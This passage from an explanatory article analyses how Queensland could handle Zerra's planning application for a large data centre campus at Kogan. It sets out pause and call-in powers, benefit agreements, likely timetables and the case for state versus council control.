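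Under this model, "community support" means a council's signature, and doesn't require a vote, a survey or a majority of submissions. If Queensland used the same model for data centres, Zerra could meet the requirement by reaching an agreement with Western Downs Regional Council, even though nearly all the submissions opposed the project or asked for a delay.

In an options analysis for the wind and solar rules, the Queensland Government also considered a looser test, under which the decision-maker would weigh community acceptance against other matters in the ordinary assessment. Developers would not have had to seek an agreement. At Kogan, that approach would give the submissions more direct influence but the council less bargaining power.

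The official guides do not give the number of projects that went ahead or stopped after the system began, so its effect on project numbers is unclear. A fall in wind farm applications would be hard to attribute to the system, because Bleijie was also pausing, calling in and refusing wind farms in 2025. Some developers have completed the process. In October 2026 Energy-Storage.news reported that Eku Energy had signed agreements with the Gladstone and Western Downs councils for two battery projects. The Western Downs council, which is handling Zerra's application, has therefore already negotiated one.

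At Kogan, a social impact assessment would also have to settle the developer's conflicting forecasts of the permanent workforce.

### Could new rules apply to an application already lodged?

The council must normally apply the planning rules in force when an application became properly made, though it can give weight to later ones. This protects a developer from new standards, but it does not stop the state from changing who decides or from declaring that an application no longer counts.

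The state did this with large batteries. When the new rules began on 12 December 2025, every undecided application for a battery of 50 MW or more became "not properly made", according to the Queensland Government. Developers had to complete a social impact assessment and a benefit agreement, then apply again to the state. Applications for smaller batteries stayed with councils under the old rules. The July 2025 changes also provided for undecided wind and solar applications, according to the Queensland Government's *Planning Regulation 2017* summary.

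The government made the battery changes by regulation. It could probably add data centres to the system the same way, which would be much quicker than passing a bill. It already has a definition of data centres, from the August law that excluded them from the fast track for strategic projects.

The state has three main choices for the Kogan application. It could leave the application with the council, take it over at its present stage, or make Zerra start again. Starting again would be the most disruptive, because Zerra would need a new public notice period and people who had already made submissions would probably have to make new ones to keep their appeal rights.

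The argument for including Kogan is that rules for large data centres would achieve much less if they exempted the largest one. But Zerra applied under the law as it stood and has already been through public consultation. Making it repeat the process would show other investors that Queensland can change the rules partway through an application. Moving the application to the state without restarting it would reduce that harm, and the state could still ask for a benefit agreement before deciding.

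### What each outcome would mean for the timetable

The dates below assume that the first building takes 12 months to construct, the fastest pace implied by the developer's economic assessment. They also assume that nobody appeals an approval and that the grid connection is ready in time.

| Outcome | Who decides | Who could appeal on the merits | First building finished, at the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
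| Council approves after the pause | Council | Submitters, or Zerra over conditions | About April 2028 |
| Council refuses | Council | Zerra | Only after a successful appeal |
| Minister calls in and approves | Minister | Nobody | Early 2028 |
| Minister calls in and refuses | Minister | Nobody | Only after a new application |
| Second pause of the same length, then council approval | Council | Submitters, or Zerra over conditions | About July 2028 |
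| Zerra must apply again under new rules | Probably the state agency | Submitters and Zerra, if the battery model applies | Early 2029 |

The last date is only an illustration. It allows six months from March 2027 for the study and agreement, then three months, about as long as last time, from lodging the application to the close of submissions. The decision would follow in early 2028.

The first building would not be finished in 2027 under any of these outcomes. Anthropic could start there that year only if Zerra opened part of the building early, which would require approval in the first half of the year and no appeal.

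### If the council decides

Under the Queensland Government's May 2025 version of the Planning Act, a direction not to decide stops the process for administering an application. The process resumes the day after the pause ends, so the council will have only the time it had left in November.

Bleijie could end the pause earlier by ordering a decision. In a notice the Queensland Government published in April 2025, he gave the state's planning chief executive 20 business days to decide on the Bungaban wind farm and 26 to decide on Wongalee.

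He could also address the project's statewide effects while leaving the decision with the council. The Act lets him direct a council to attach particular conditions to any approval, or to give only a preliminary approval, which accepts a project in principle without authorising the work. For instance, he could order a condition that allowed the second building only after new generation was running. Because the council would still make the decision, submitters should keep their right to appeal an approval in court.

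If the council approves the data centre, the main threat to the timetable is an appeal, which any one of several hundred parties could file. A refusal would probably also end up in court, because Zerra and its partners need this site.

An approval would give Zerra six years to begin the new use before the approval lapsed, which would leave time to recover from delays. The approval could also set a different period.

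### If the minister calls it in

To call in the application, Bleijie must consult and issue the call-in notice before the pause ends. He planned only ten days of consultation for a call-in he proposed on the Gold Coast, so he may not need to start until early February. The ten-day figure comes from a government statement reposted by the state MP Ros Bates, one of three MPs who had asked him to act in that case.

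If Bleijie called the project in, he would have 30 business days to decide once any remaining procedural steps were complete, or 50 if he extended the deadline. If he called it in on the last possible day and no earlier steps needed repeating, his deadline would fall between mid-April and late May 2027.

He would also have much more freedom than the council. The Act lets the minister consider anything he thinks relevant and ignore the advice of referral agencies. He is also not bound by the usual rule of applying the standards in force when an application was lodged, so he could judge the campus against the new data centre framework, even if it was still a draft.

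A ministerial approval is the quickest of these outcomes for Anthropic, because no merits appeal could delay construction. A refusal would probably end the current application and leave no realistic chance of meeting lease conditions that depend on planning permission.

The state could still take over the decision after the call-in deadline. Under the May 2025 text, the minister could also declare an application to be "State facilitated development", which moves the decision to the state's planning chief executive. The project must serve an urban purpose, which can include industry but not rural uses, be an identified priority for the state, and meet criteria set by regulation. Naming the campus a priority would be awkward for the government, which excluded data centres from its strategic projects law in August.

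### If the pause continues

The Act appears to allow a second pause. A direction not to decide must last at least 20 business days, but the Act sets no maximum, and the minister may give "a further direction" while the first is in force. A second pause of another 60 business days would last until late May or early June 2027. The two later wind farm directions ordered decisions instead of extending the pause, so they don't show whether a second pause is allowed.

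It is unclear whether a second pause would also extend the deadline for a call-in. The Act bars a call-in after "the stated period ends" but does not say what happens when a new order sets another period. If Bleijie wants to use a call-in, it would be safer to do so before the first pause ends.

During a longer pause, there would be no council decision to appeal. Zerra could ask a court to review whether the order was lawful, but the case might take longer than the pause. The state would gain time to finish its rules, and perhaps to see the federal legislation planned for early 2027. Anthropic would get closer to any cut-off date in its lease.

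### If Zerra changes or withdraws the plan

Zerra could ask for permission to build just the first building for now. Anthropic appears to have leased only that building, which would need about a quarter of the campus's power. The smaller plan would greatly weaken the argument that the project could use a fifth of the state's electricity, though it would not resolve concerns about noise or construction traffic. But Zerra would have to charge the cost of roads and substations to one building without knowing whether it could build the others.

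If Zerra divided the project into stages, winning approval for one building and then applying to add more, the public could comment again. When a developer requests a major change within a year of an approval, the Act also counts proper submissions on the original application as submissions on the change.

If Zerra withdrew its application, there would be no decision to make and no right of appeal. It might withdraw if it expected a refusal, or if starting again under the new rules looked quicker than a long court case. It could also look for a site in New South Wales, where the state decides large applications and promises to assess within 75 days those that meet its standards. Developers there must still meet planning, environmental and community consultation requirements, according to Clayton Utz's *NSW draws the line*. Zerra would also lose its site beside a major substation, so a faster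 assessment might not mean an earlier opening.

### State or council control

The campus's effect on electricity is the best argument for a state decision. A campus near Dalby could raise power prices in Brisbane, where residents do not elect the Western Downs council. The state also has energy and water specialists, and it can apply the same standard to every project, so developers cannot seek out the most willing council. State control need not deter investment either. New South Wales has 19 data centre projects worth A$50.3 billion in its state assessment pipeline, according to Infrastructure NSW.

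The main objection is that Queensland's government has an interest in the result. The premier announced Anthropic's agreement in parliament, and the state owns power stations that could sell electricity to the campus, so a minister may be too ready to approve the project. The risk is greater with a call-in, because nobody can appeal on the merits. The battery model is safer, since a state agency decides and submitters can still go to court.

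Supporters of council control can point to the data centre's local effects. Councillors know which roads flood and how few homes are for rent in Dalby, and they answer to the residents who live with the noise. Moving the decision to the state government would weaken that accountability.

But a council can also give too much weight to its own district. The Western Downs would receive most of the local jobs and any payments under a benefit agreement, while households across Queensland would pay higher power prices. A council could also refuse a project because it would be unpopular nearby, even though it would benefit the state.

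The system for wind and solar projects works better than giving either government both jobs, because the council negotiates for its residents and the state decides the application. The council also doesn't have to judge a project after agreeing to take the developer's money. The system would work for data centres only if the state also set firm tests for power and water, since a benefit agreement with one council doesn't help electricity customers elsewhere.
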